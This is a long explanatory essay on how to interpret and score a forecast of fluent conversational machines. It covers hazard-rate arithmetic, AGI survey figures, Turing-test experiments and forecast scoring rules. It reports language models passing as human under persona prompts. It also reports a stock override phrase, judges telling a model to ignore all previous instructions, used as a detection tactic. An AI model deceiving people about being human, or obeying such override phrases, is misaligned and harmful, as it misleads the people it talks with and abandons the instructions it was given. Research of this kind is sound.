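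| Chance by the end of 2100 | How it builds up | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Constant hazard rate | 21% | 50% |
| 90% | Evenly over the century | 9% | 27% |
| 90% | Hazard rate grows in proportion to time | 2% | 19% |
| 60% | Constant hazard rate | 9% | 24% |
| 99% | Constant hazard rate | 37% | 75% |
| 10% ("far future") | Constant hazard rate | 1% | 3% |

The last row is for a speaker who put fluent machines in "the far future" and meant only a 10% chance by 2100. The 10% is an assumption, because "the far future" has no agreed starting point. The rows for 60% and 99% show that the number chosen for "will" matters most near the top of the scale. With a constant hazard rate, going from 90% to 99% raises the chance within 30 years from 50% to 75%.

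A constant hazard rate also implies that the event will happen eventually, so it leaves nothing for "never". Suppose the speaker thinks there is a 5% chance that fluent machines are simply impossible, but still gives 90% by 2100. The formula becomes

P(by *t*) = 0.95 × (1 − exp(−*ht*)),

and *h* has to rise to about 2.9% a year to reach 90% in time. The chances within 10 and 30 years go up to 24% and 56%. It may seem odd that admitting the event might be impossible makes it more likely soon, but the speaker has kept the same 90% for this century and moved some of the rest from "after 2100" to "never".

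Surveys that report two dates give some idea of which shape is realistic. Adamczewski recommends summarising AI Impacts' results as a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. Counting from the end of 2023, shortly after the researchers answered, this gives a hazard rate of about 0.9% a year up to 2048 and about 2.5% a year after that. If we had known only the second date and assumed a constant rate, we would have inferred a 39% chance by 2048, nearly twice the 20% in the summary. So these researchers expected the rate to rise. However, they were asked about automation, and the speaker of the sample sentence may have thought differently about conversation.

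"Within this century" does not determine the near-term chance, even if the judge knows that the speaker was 90% sure. Under these three shapes alone, the chance within 10 years ranges from about 2% to 21%, and a speaker who expected a breakthrough in 2005 would have put it higher.

### When a precaution is worth buying

A hypothetical bank in 2001 has telephone staff who can usually tell when a caller is not a genuine customer. If machines become fluent within the next 30 years, thieves will use them to get past the staff, and the bank will lose £20 million. A different security system, costing £1 million, would prevent the loss.

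If the chance of fluent machines within 30 years is *p*, the average loss without the new system is *p* × £20 million. The bank should buy the system if *p* is above 5%, because the average loss then exceeds £1 million. For a 90% chance by 2100, the average loss is about £10 million with a constant hazard rate and £5.4 million with the even spread. Someone who was only 60% sure would still recommend the system. On the "far future" reading, the average loss is about £600,000, so the bank should not buy it.

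The choice between shapes does not affect this decision, since they all put *p* well above 5%. The choice would matter if the bank planned to replace its telephone service after ten years anyway. The constant rate and the even spread would then give 21% and 9%, which still justify buying, but the growing hazard rate would give only 2%.

The 5% rule assumes that the bank cares only about average losses. If losing £20 million would ruin the bank, it might sensibly buy the system even at a probability of 3%, just as people buy house insurance that costs more than the average claim.

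Discounting means counting a future loss for less than the same loss today, because money not spent now can earn interest. At 3% a year, a loss *t* years away counts for exp(−0.03*t*) of its full size. If machines are equally likely to arrive at any time in the 30 years, the £20 million is worth about £13 million on average, and the bank needs a probability of about 7.6% to justify buying. If they could arrive only at the end of the 30 years, it would need about 12%. Discounting can change the decision in borderline cases. For example, reading "the far future" as a 20% chance by 2100, with a constant hazard rate, gives a 6.5% chance within 30 years. At that probability, the bank should buy only if it ignores discounting.

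The bank may also be able to wait. Suppose, optimistically, that by the end of 2010 everyone will know whether fluent machines are coming in the following twenty years, and the system will still cost £1 million. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to time, waiting costs about £460,000 in average losses from machines that arrive in the first ten years. The bank also has about a 16% chance of having to buy the system later, which adds an average of £160,000. The total of about £620,000 is less than the £1 million cost of buying now, so the bank should wait, even though buying now is much better than never buying. With a constant hazard rate, the average loss over those ten years would be more than £4 million, and waiting would be a serious mistake. Waiting is also less attractive if the system takes years to install.

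People who receive the forecast in words may decide differently from people who receive the number. In one experiment Teigen describes, participants advised a patient on a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would. People take both phrases to mean a chance of 30–35%. Of those who saw only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment. A bank manager might likewise buy the new system after hearing that fluent machines are "possible" by 2030 but refuse it after hearing that they are "far from certain", without learning anything different about the odds.

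### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives a probability or a date on the assumption that something else happens. Hanson's 2017 answer was conditional because it depended on whether engineers manage to emulate brains. To turn it into an overall chance for the next century, a reader would also need to know how likely he thought brain emulation was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked them how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by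 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates apply only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The overall chance is

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The next table does the same for the other dates. It also shows the probabilities under a constant hazard rate from spring 2026, chosen so that the cumulative probability reaches 80% by the start of 2100 in this case too.

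| Date | Chance, given agreement before 2100 | Overall chance | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058 if we draw a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. A constant rate of about 2.2% a year fits the experts' answers quite well, though they put less of the chance in the first few years than that rate implies. Someone who knew only the 80% and spread it evenly would have guessed 27% by 2050.

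The 40% is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians from separate questions, and the middle person on one may not be the middle person on the other. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The second gives 80% and 20%, and the third gives 50% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' overall chances by 2050 are about 86%, 16% and 25%, so the median is 25%. If the members had ranked in the same order on both questions, 40% would have been exact. People who think AGI is likely this century probably tend to expect it sooner, so the true figure may be close to 40%. The institute could calculate it by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

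The panel was also forecasting something harder than conversation. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Negotiators and counsellors do most of their work by talking, so a system that met this standard would almost have to be fluent. The experts' 40% is therefore roughly a minimum probability for fluent conversation by 2050, though not for passing the Turing test.

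## Deciding whether the event has happened

Language models have met the weakest of the three criteria for the sample sentence. The main experiments don't settle whether the models have met the middle criterion, because none of the experiments follows it exactly. Speech systems fell well short of the strict criterion when researchers tested them in 2025.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of the 30 judges at a contest in London that it was human. The organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Shieber and Kurzweil thought judges had been too ready to forgive the character's mistakes.

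Critics also rejected Warwick's 30% pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues point out that he took it from Turing's forecast, not from Turing's standard for winning the game. Goostman was not the first program to reach that mark, since PC Therapist had fooled five of ten judges in 1991.

The weak criterion accepts a 30% pass mark and a chatbot that poses as a child, but it requires at least 100 judges because luck affects the result too much with only 30. A chatbot that fools 20% of judges in the long run has about a 6% chance of fooling ten or more out of 30. The London contest had five chatbots, and if each had that long-run rate, there was about a 27% chance that at least one would fool ten or more judges.

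### GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt

The best evidence that a program has met the weak criterion comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They registered their hypotheses in advance, ran two experiments, and first released the results in March 2025. One experiment used 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the other used 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, then said which was the person. The two conversations together could last at most five minutes, and a typical conversation had only eight messages.

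When GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was told to play a particular character, judges chose it as the human in 73% of its 254 games. They chose LLaMa-3.1, a model from Meta, in 56% of its games with the same instructions. Each participant judged four games, only one of which involved GPT-4.5 in character, so the 254 games had about 254 different judges, which is easily enough for the weak criterion.

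A perfect imitator would be picked as the human in about 50% of games, so GPT-4.5's rate of 73% means that the judges were not guessing. They noticed some difference between the players and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who knew this could have identified GPT-4.5 in 73% of games by reversing the judges' verdicts, so in the strictest sense it was distinguishable from a person.

Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, one might usually win because of their personality or writing style. The 73% score shows that ordinary judges could not identify the machine in five minutes, but a score above 50% does not mean that a machine converses better than people.

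The character was a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. They also tested a shorter prompt that gave the model some background, such as recent news, and told it to convince the judge that it was human. With the shorter prompt, GPT-4.5's rate fell by half to 36%, and LLaMa's fell to 38%. Both figures are above Turing's 30%, but among the undergraduates alone, the rates were only 28% and 26%.

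GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 21%, but it received only the shorter prompt, so the score is weak evidence of its ability. In an earlier experiment where judges talked to one partner at a time, they took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time when it had a character to play.

The three criteria allow a prompt like the one the model was given, though some of the credit for the result might seem to belong to whoever wrote it. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail because it would identify itself as an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to prompt the models to be indistinguishable from people. The prompt gave the model a style and some facts, but it could not contain answers to everything a stranger might ask.

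ELIZA, a 1960s program, was included to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine. They usually did, but they still chose it as the human 23% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the experiment was badly set up, partly because judges earned no bonus for being right. Jones and Bergen found that some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Either way, a rate slightly above 30% would be weak evidence of fluency, since ELIZA came within seven points of 30%.

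### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and fifteen-minute games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with the newer GPT-5 and gave it the same character. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games, LLaMa in 56% of 151, and ELIZA in 17% of 95. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

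Two programs, LLaMa and ELIZA, played in both the shorter and longer versions. Among people recruited through Prolific, LLaMa's rate fell from 65% to 56% in the longer version, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Chance alone would produce a change as large as either of these about one time in ten. Both rates fell, so longer conversations probably help judges a little, although the later judges may also have had more practice with chatbots.

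### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand got a very different result when they let 37 judges question GPT-4-Turbo and a hidden person for as long as they liked. Thirty-six identified the machine. In another 37 games, a man imitated a woman, and only 16 judges identified the players correctly. (One sentence in the paper swaps the results of the two games, but the abstract and the statistical tables make clear which is which.) A program that fooled 30% of judges in the long run would do as badly as GPT-4-Turbo in only about one in 30,000 experiments of this size.

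Shorter time limits seem unlikely to be the main reason machines passed elsewhere, though Temtsin and colleagues suggest they may explain it. Half of their own judges decided within about 12 minutes, while Jones and Bergen's later judges had 15 minutes and did no better than chance. A short limit also does not guarantee a pass. In an experiment by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, which Temtsin and colleagues criticise for its small sample, judges caught ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

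The length of the game did not significantly affect whether the Canterbury judges were right. But this is weak evidence that time makes no difference, because only one judge failed to spot the machine, and judges who found the task easy could stop early.

The two teams tested different models with different instructions. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which was older than GPT-4.5, and chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. They asked it for formal language, deliberate grammatical errors and at most two sentences at a time, an odd mixture for a student chatting with a stranger. Jones and Bergen's character wrote casually. Jones and Bergen's software also delayed each reply according to its length, while Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to wait before answering. A language model cannot follow an instruction to wait, so unless Temtsin and colleagues' software also added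 a delay, the replies may have arrived suspiciously fast.

The procedures also differed. The Canterbury judges practised first, played one game each, and sat in a room the experimenter could watch by camera. Jones and Bergen's participants took part online, judged four games and played the hidden person in four others. Rahimov and colleagues think switching roles may have confused the participants.

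Rahimov and colleagues' comparison of a two-minute chat with a five-minute side-by-side game shows how much a test's set-up can matter. They instructed Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to act like a person with quirks and typing errors. In the short chat, 44% of 41 judges recognised it as a machine, and in the longer game 71% of 31 judges did. The two tests differed in several ways, so the results don't show which difference helped the judges most. Even in the harder game, the model came surprisingly close to Turing's standard, fooling nine of the 31 judges when ten would have been enough.

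The Canterbury and San Diego results do not refute each other. GPT-4-Turbo failed at Canterbury with the instructions it was given, which does not show that GPT-4.5 would have failed the same test.

### Finnish strangers and old friends

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. After 36 completed games in May 2026, 17 judges had correctly identified the human (47%), 16 had chosen the machine (44%), and three were undecided.

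Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions, so that the result would depend less on their skill with prompts. The model proposed playing a casual Finnish adult who sometimes forgets details and dodges questions. They added only the length of the human's answer, so that the model could match it. This prevented judges from spotting the machine by its long replies, but a person in an ordinary conversation isn't given a length to match.

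Many judges thought colloquial Finnish was a sign of a human author. They gave it as a reason in 23 assessments, only two of which were correct. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they are not evidence about long conversations, because a typical judge asked only five questions and everyone had to answer someone else's questions while judging. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games contained more conversation.

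With 36 judges, the true rate at which judges mistake the machine for a person could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Segersven and Henttonen counted the result as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better or worse than chance. That rule makes a small study easier to pass than a large one, because a real difference is less likely to be statistically significant with fewer judges. A fixed threshold, such as the middling criterion's requirement that the machine fool 45% of at least 200 judges, avoids this problem.

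Judges who know the hidden person ought to be harder to fool. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used such judges with a machine that imitated one of the paper's own authors, drawing on ten years of that author's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each exchanged messages with the author and the machine, and seven of them (35%) chose the machine. In ten other rounds, the machine competed with the author's friends at imitating the author, and the judge preferred the machine seven times. Both samples are too small to rule out that the judges were guessing. The judges also had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, so they could not simply ask about shared memories.

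### Speech, long conversations and expert judges

In 2025, machines passed for human far less often in speech than in text. By September, Li and colleagues had collected 2,968 judgements on recorded conversations. Listeners took the machine for a human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. Machines would probably have passed even less often in live conversation, with its interruptions and delays.

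Artificial voices do not fully explain the poor results. Li and colleagues also had speech software read scripted dialogues aloud, and listeners accepted about 36% of these as human, a higher share than for most of the systems that had to hold a conversation themselves. The conversational systems often praised, thanked and apologised too much, and one reacted to a five-day trip to Korea as if it were an astonishing achievement.

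Human listeners told these recordings apart correctly 73% of the time, compared with 96% for a program that Li and colleagues trained for the purpose. The criteria for the sample sentence use human judges, so the program's accuracy does not affect the verdict, but a machine that fools people may still be easy for another machine to recognise.

The 2025 figures cannot show how newer speech systems would do, and there is even less evidence about long conversations with expert judges. Jones and Bergen leave hour-long games and judges with expertise in AI or psychology to future work. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science students because Turing said in 1952 that his judges should not be experts on machines.

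Experts might not be much better than other people at telling machines from people. In all three of Jones and Bergen's experiments, participants who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. Li and colleagues found that familiarity with AI helped, but their listeners were judging speech. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore all previous ones. Few ordinary judges tried this, but most experts would think of it immediately.

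### The results and the verdicts

The first table gives the share of judgements in which people took the machine for the human.

| Test | Machine | Time allowed | Games or judges | Share taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London contest, 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 5 minutes | 30 | 33% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a character | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1 with a character | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
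| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o, shorter prompt | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | GPT-5 with a character | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Rahimov and colleagues, harder version | Llama 3.2 1B with a character | 5 minutes | 31 | 29% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | No limit | 36 | 44% |
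| Wellyanto and colleagues | Imitation of one author | 10 minutes | 20 | 35% |
| Li and colleagues | Nine speech systems | Recordings, mostly under a minute | 2,968 judgements, including recordings of people | 7–31% |

Applied to the three criteria, this evidence gives the following verdicts.

| Criterion | Verdict | Earliest defensible date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Met | March 2025 | GPT-4.5 fooled 73% of about 254 judges |
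| Middling | Untested | None yet | GPT-5's games were too short and too few, and judges had no bonus |
| Strict | Not met in 2025, untested since | None yet | No speech system fooled more than 31% of listeners |

The date for the weak criterion could be slightly earlier, in 2024, if judges did not have to talk to both a machine and a person. That year Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of 100 five-minute conversations, but each judge talked to only one partner and so could not compare the machine with a person.

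GPT-5 came close to meeting the middling criterion. It fooled 59% of judges, against a required 45%, while playing a fluent young adult. But it faced 150 judges instead of 200, and they had to decide after fifteen minutes with no bonus at stake. A proper test would remove these advantages and could lower its score by many points, but the 14-point margin still makes a pass more likely than not.

None of these experiments can settle the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, which gives each judge two hours with every candidate. Metaculus forecasters were still estimating Kurzweil's chance of winning at the end of October 2025, so the bet was open then.

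### Whether a capability counts before anyone tests it

One might say that the event has already happened if a machine could meet the middling criterion today, even if nobody has run the test. The sample sentence is about what machines will be able to do, and a runner who can cover a mile in four minutes has that ability even when nobody is timing. Turing's forecast is also about what can be done, since he wrote that it "will be possible" to program a good player.

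Waiting for a test can make the recorded date depend on funding or commercial decisions. Jones and Bergen could not include GPT-4.5 in their longer experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn it. If GPT-4.5 could have passed a fifteen-minute test in early 2025, a record based only on tests will show a date that is too late.

Counting untested abilities is unreliable because people predict them badly. Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that ChatGPT would fail in Finnish, but it did not. Someone who had seen only GPT-4o's 21% might have concluded that it could not pass for a person, although it had done so in an easier test with better instructions. If judges could rely on such impressions, supporters would declare each criterion met years before critics did, and written criteria would be of little use.

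A judge can record both the date a test first showed that a machine met the criterion and the date that machine first became available. For the weak criterion, the test date is March 2025. LLaMa-3.1 was one of the machines that passed, and Meta had released it in July 2024, so a machine with the ability existed by then, even if nobody had yet given it the right character to play.

The second date matters if the test comes after a deadline. If a laboratory builds a machine in 2099 and researchers test the same machine in 2102, a pass would show that the sample sentence was true, provided the judge knows that nobody improved the machine in between. Criteria that require a published result or a formal session by a certain date, such as those of the Metaculus question and the bet, would not count the later test.

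### Whether critics raised the bar

After a machine passes, some people say the test was too easy. One response on the Effective Altruism Forum to the 2025 results in *Large language models pass the Turing test* was that nobody should declare a pass until a machine had succeeded under further conditions. Supporters of the machines can reply that critics will always find another condition.

The accusation is unfair to anyone who asked for the harder test beforehand. Kapor agreed to two-hour interviews in 2002, Baum and colleagues had an hour's conversation in mind in 2009, and Shieber asked for open-ended questioning in 2014. They all wrote before any language model had passed, and they have no need to change their minds because of the five-minute results.

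Other researchers want the test to get harder as machines improve. Wellyanto and colleagues proposed their test because language models now do well at the ordinary imitation game. Rahimov and colleagues think the test should evolve with AI, and describe an "Ultimate Turing Test" that would also cover images, speech and programming. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) objects that the classical test captures only a narrow slice of natural conversation. Harder tests make sense for measuring new systems, but they cannot show whether a forecast made in 2001 came true, because the forecaster predicted fluent conversation and did not mention programming.

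Some disagreements that seem to be about the standard for conversation are about a different event, such as machines becoming able to think. Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems, and only indirectly of its intelligence. A critic can therefore accept their results and deny that GPT-4.5 thinks without changing the standard for conversation.

People who announce successes can also change the standard. Warwick treated Turing's 30% as a pass mark in 2014, while Jones and Bergen required the machine to do about as well as the people it competed with. Copeland's reading seems to set a third standard, that the machine must fool judges as often as a man imitating a woman does. In the Canterbury experiment, though, the men fooled 57% of judges, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. For those players at least, comparing the machine with a man was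 little different from comparing it with chance.

The middle criterion is open to the same suspicion, because parts of it draw on studies from 2025 and 2026. Its 30-minute limit comes from how long the Canterbury judges took, and someone who thinks the speaker meant a five-minute chat could say it raises the standard. But comparing a machine with a hidden person goes back to Turing in 1950, and the requirement of a fluent adult comes from the complaints about Goostman in 2014. If someone judging the forecast removed the bonus and allowed fifteen minutes instead of thirty, GPT-5 would fall short only because it faced 150 judges instead of 200.

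## Scoring the forecast before and after its deadline

By the weak criterion, the sample sentence came true about 75 years before its deadline, so a judge can already score it. By the other two criteria, it is still a censored forecast, meaning that no one has shown that its event has happened and its deadline has not passed. Many long-range forecasts are censored, and a judge who ignores them will get misleading results.

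### Scoring a single probability

The squared-difference rule from the opening section is called the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. With *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome (1 or 0),

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice as large as those most people now use. In his example, a forecaster gave a probability of rain on ten occasions, three of which were wet, and scored 0.19. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The 0.19 means little without a simple forecast like this to compare it with.

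The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome).

Lower is better for both scores. The table covers the range of probabilities that the word "will" in the sample sentence might express.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it does not |
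|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. When a forecast fails, a stated probability of 99% instead of 90% doubles the logarithmic score but raises the Brier score by only about a fifth. The Brier score is therefore safer when the judge had to guess the probability from the forecast's wording.

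Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If the judge instead used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, she could expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.34 for saying 90%, and she would do better still by claiming to be certain.

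### Scoring a distribution over years

A forecaster who gives several dates has told the judge more than a single probability can. The quantile score grades each date separately. If a forecaster gives the event a chance *α* of happening by year *x*, and it happens in year *t*, the penalty in years is

*α*(*t* − *x*) if the event comes after *x*, and (1 − *α*)(*x* − *t*) if it comes at or before *x*.

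Participants at the AGI-09 conference gave a Turing test pass a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts. If a machine passed in 2025, the penalty would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years for the 10% date, 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 for the 50% date and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the 90% date, for a total of 13. If every date had been ten years later, the total would have been 23. The penalty for the 10% date would have grown ninefold, because the machine would have passed before 2030, which the group would have given only a 10% chance.

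A straight line between the first two dates puts 2025 at the group's 20th percentile, so the group gave the event a 20% chance of happening by then. If a group's probabilities are right, one event in five should come that early, so this result isn't evidence that the participants were badly calibrated. It does show that they tended to expect the event later than it came. The assumed date of 2025 also rests on a lenient standard, the five-minute test, while some participants may have had an hour's conversation in mind.

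The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution. It treats "by 2010", "by 2011" and so on as separate yes-or-no forecasts, gives each a Brier score, and adds them up. If *F*(*s*) is the stated chance that the event happens by time *s*, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − *o*(*s*))² d*s*,

where *o*(*s*) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. For AGI-09, with the event in 2025, the score for "by 2020" is only 0.01, because the group gave 10% to something that had not happened. For "by 2030" it is 0.49, because the group gave about 30% to something that had. With straight lines between the dates, starting from zero in 2009, the total up to 2075 is about 10.2 years. A forecaster who was certain of 2040 would have scored 15, so the group gained something by admitting its uncertainty.

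### Why early scores favour people who said yes

A forecast that something will happen "within this century" can be proved right on any day but wrong only when the century ends. Suppose two people in 2001 each estimate the probability that each of ten inventions will appear by 2100. One gives 90% every time and the other 30%. By 2026 two of the inventions have appeared. On those two, the first person's average Brier score is 0.01 and the second's is 0.49, so the first looks far better. If one more invention appears by 2100 and the other seven never do, the final averages are 0.57 and 0.21, and the second person has the much better score.

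Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. When Lehmann checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low, because he could count the events that had come early but not those that would not happen by their deadlines. He then examined 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, of which 35 had settled ahead of a deadline that was still in the future. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is small, but it came from less than 2% of the questions. In a collection of forecasts about this century, every settled forecast would have settled ahead of its deadline, as those 35 did.

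Forecasts about AI show the same effect. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon found that seven of 41 questions asking for a date had settled, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. If anything, the forecasters had expected events too soon, although the settled questions alone make them look too cautious. They had given 11 of the 41 questions at least a 25% chance of settling by the time Dillon checked. Even at the lowest probabilities consistent with Dillon's groupings, about six of those 11 should have settled, but only four had.

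People who test language models on old questions face a related problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone from 2035 asking whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the question can already be marked, the answer must be yes, since nobody could know by 2035 that it was no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another gave away their answers in this way. A model could score well on these questions by inferring the answers from the fact that they had already been marked.

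### Keeping censored forecasts in the count

Lehmann's simplest remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not yet passed, including those that have already come true. This removes the bias, but anyone judging the sample sentence would have to wait until 2101. He prefers to collect forecasts as probability distributions over years, because a judge can then score the part covering years that have already passed.

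Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, explain how to score forecasts of an event that may not have happened yet. The judge chooses one cut-off date for all the forecasts and adds up the yearly Brier scores up to that date. If the event has not happened by then, it counts as 0 in every one of those years. Later years do not affect the score, so the method also works when a forecaster gives some probability to "never".

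Taggart and colleagues tested the method on five imaginary forecasters and 10,000 simulated products, all of which eventually failed. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly, and a second had the same information but predicted failures too early. When the researchers scored only the products that had failed within four months, about 21% of the total, the second forecaster did better, with a score of 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). When they scored all the products, using a six-month cut-off, the first did better, with 0.232 against 0.275.

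The next table applies a cut-off of 2026 to AGI-09. The same straight-line estimate as before puts the group's probability of the event by then at 22%. The right-hand column applies if no machine has met the criterion. This is only an assumption for the middling criterion, which has not been tested.

| Score for AGI-09, up to 2026 | Event came in 2025 | Event has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "by 2026" | 0.61 | 0.05 |
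| Logarithmic score for "by 2026" | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Quantile score, three dates together | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| CRPS | 0.78 years | 0.20 years |

The group scores better if its event hasn't happened yet, because it gave a 78% chance that the event would take longer. AGI-09 therefore looks either slightly too cautious or about right, depending on the criterion.

A judge should not average the 0.20 with the earlier figure of 10.2, which covers the period to 2075. Taggart and colleagues found that giving a full score to events that have happened and a partial score to the others also gives the best result to the forecaster who predicted failures too early. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the cut-off to cases where its date differs between forecasts, provided that the date does not depend on when the event would have happened.

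Forecasters who want a fair score before the deadline should give a median year rather than an average. Two forecasters might agree about every year up to 2026 but disagree about the 22nd century. Their average dates would differ, but nothing that happened by 2026 could show which was better. A median is easier to score because, if it falls after 2026, the judge doesn't need to know the exact year.

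Early scores also cover only the early years. In the simulation, one forecaster had good information but expected failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. The first scored better than the second with a six-month cut-off but worse with a twelve-month one. Similarly, someone who forecast the 2020s well may forecast the 2080s poorly.

The speaker of the sample sentence gave no distribution, so a judge who wants an early score has to assume one, and the score would depend mostly on that assumption. A speaker who is 90% sure the event will happen by 2100 gives it a 44% chance by the end of 2025 if the hazard rate is constant, 22.5% if the chance builds up evenly, and 13% if the hazard rate grows in proportion to time. If the event has not happened by then, the Brier scores for "by 2025" are 0.19, 0.05 and 0.02, respectively.

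### How much credit an early arrival earns

A judge can compare two readings of a forecast by how much more probable one made the outcome than the other did, instead of scoring each reading separately. The likelihood of a reading is the probability it gave to what happened. One reading of the sample sentence is "90% by 2100". A rival speaker who put fluent machines in the far future might have meant "10% by 2100".

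With constant hazard rates, these readings imply *h*₁ = 2.30% and *h*₂ = 0.105% a year. The chance that the event comes in a particular year, *t* years after the start, is roughly *h* exp(−*ht*). For an arrival 25 years after the start of 2001, the ratio is

*h*₁ exp(−25*h*₁) / *h*₂ exp(−25*h*₂) = 1.29% / 0.103% ≈ 12.6.

The first reading therefore made the arrival about 12.6 times as probable as the second did. The gap between their logarithmic scores is the natural logarithm of 12.6, or about 2.5. Someone who found the two forecasts equally believable in 2001 would now give the first a 93% chance of being the better description of the world. But we can't infer from the arrival which forecast a speaker meant in 2001; we have to judge that from the speaker's words and the context.

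The ratio depends on how each reading spreads its probability over the century.

| How the chance builds up | Chance in the year, "90% by 2100" | Chance in the year, "10% by 2100" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1.29% | 0.103% | 12.6 |
| Evenly over the century | 0.9% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Hazard rate grows in proportion to time | 1.00% | 0.052% | 19 |
| First reading mostly late, second even | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

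In the last row, the confident speaker gives 5% to the first fifty years and 85% to the next fifty. This is a natural reading of "within this century" if the phrase suggests "not soon". The speaker was far more confident than the sceptic about arrival by 2100, but both gave the same chance to arrival around 2025, so the speaker deserves no more credit for it.

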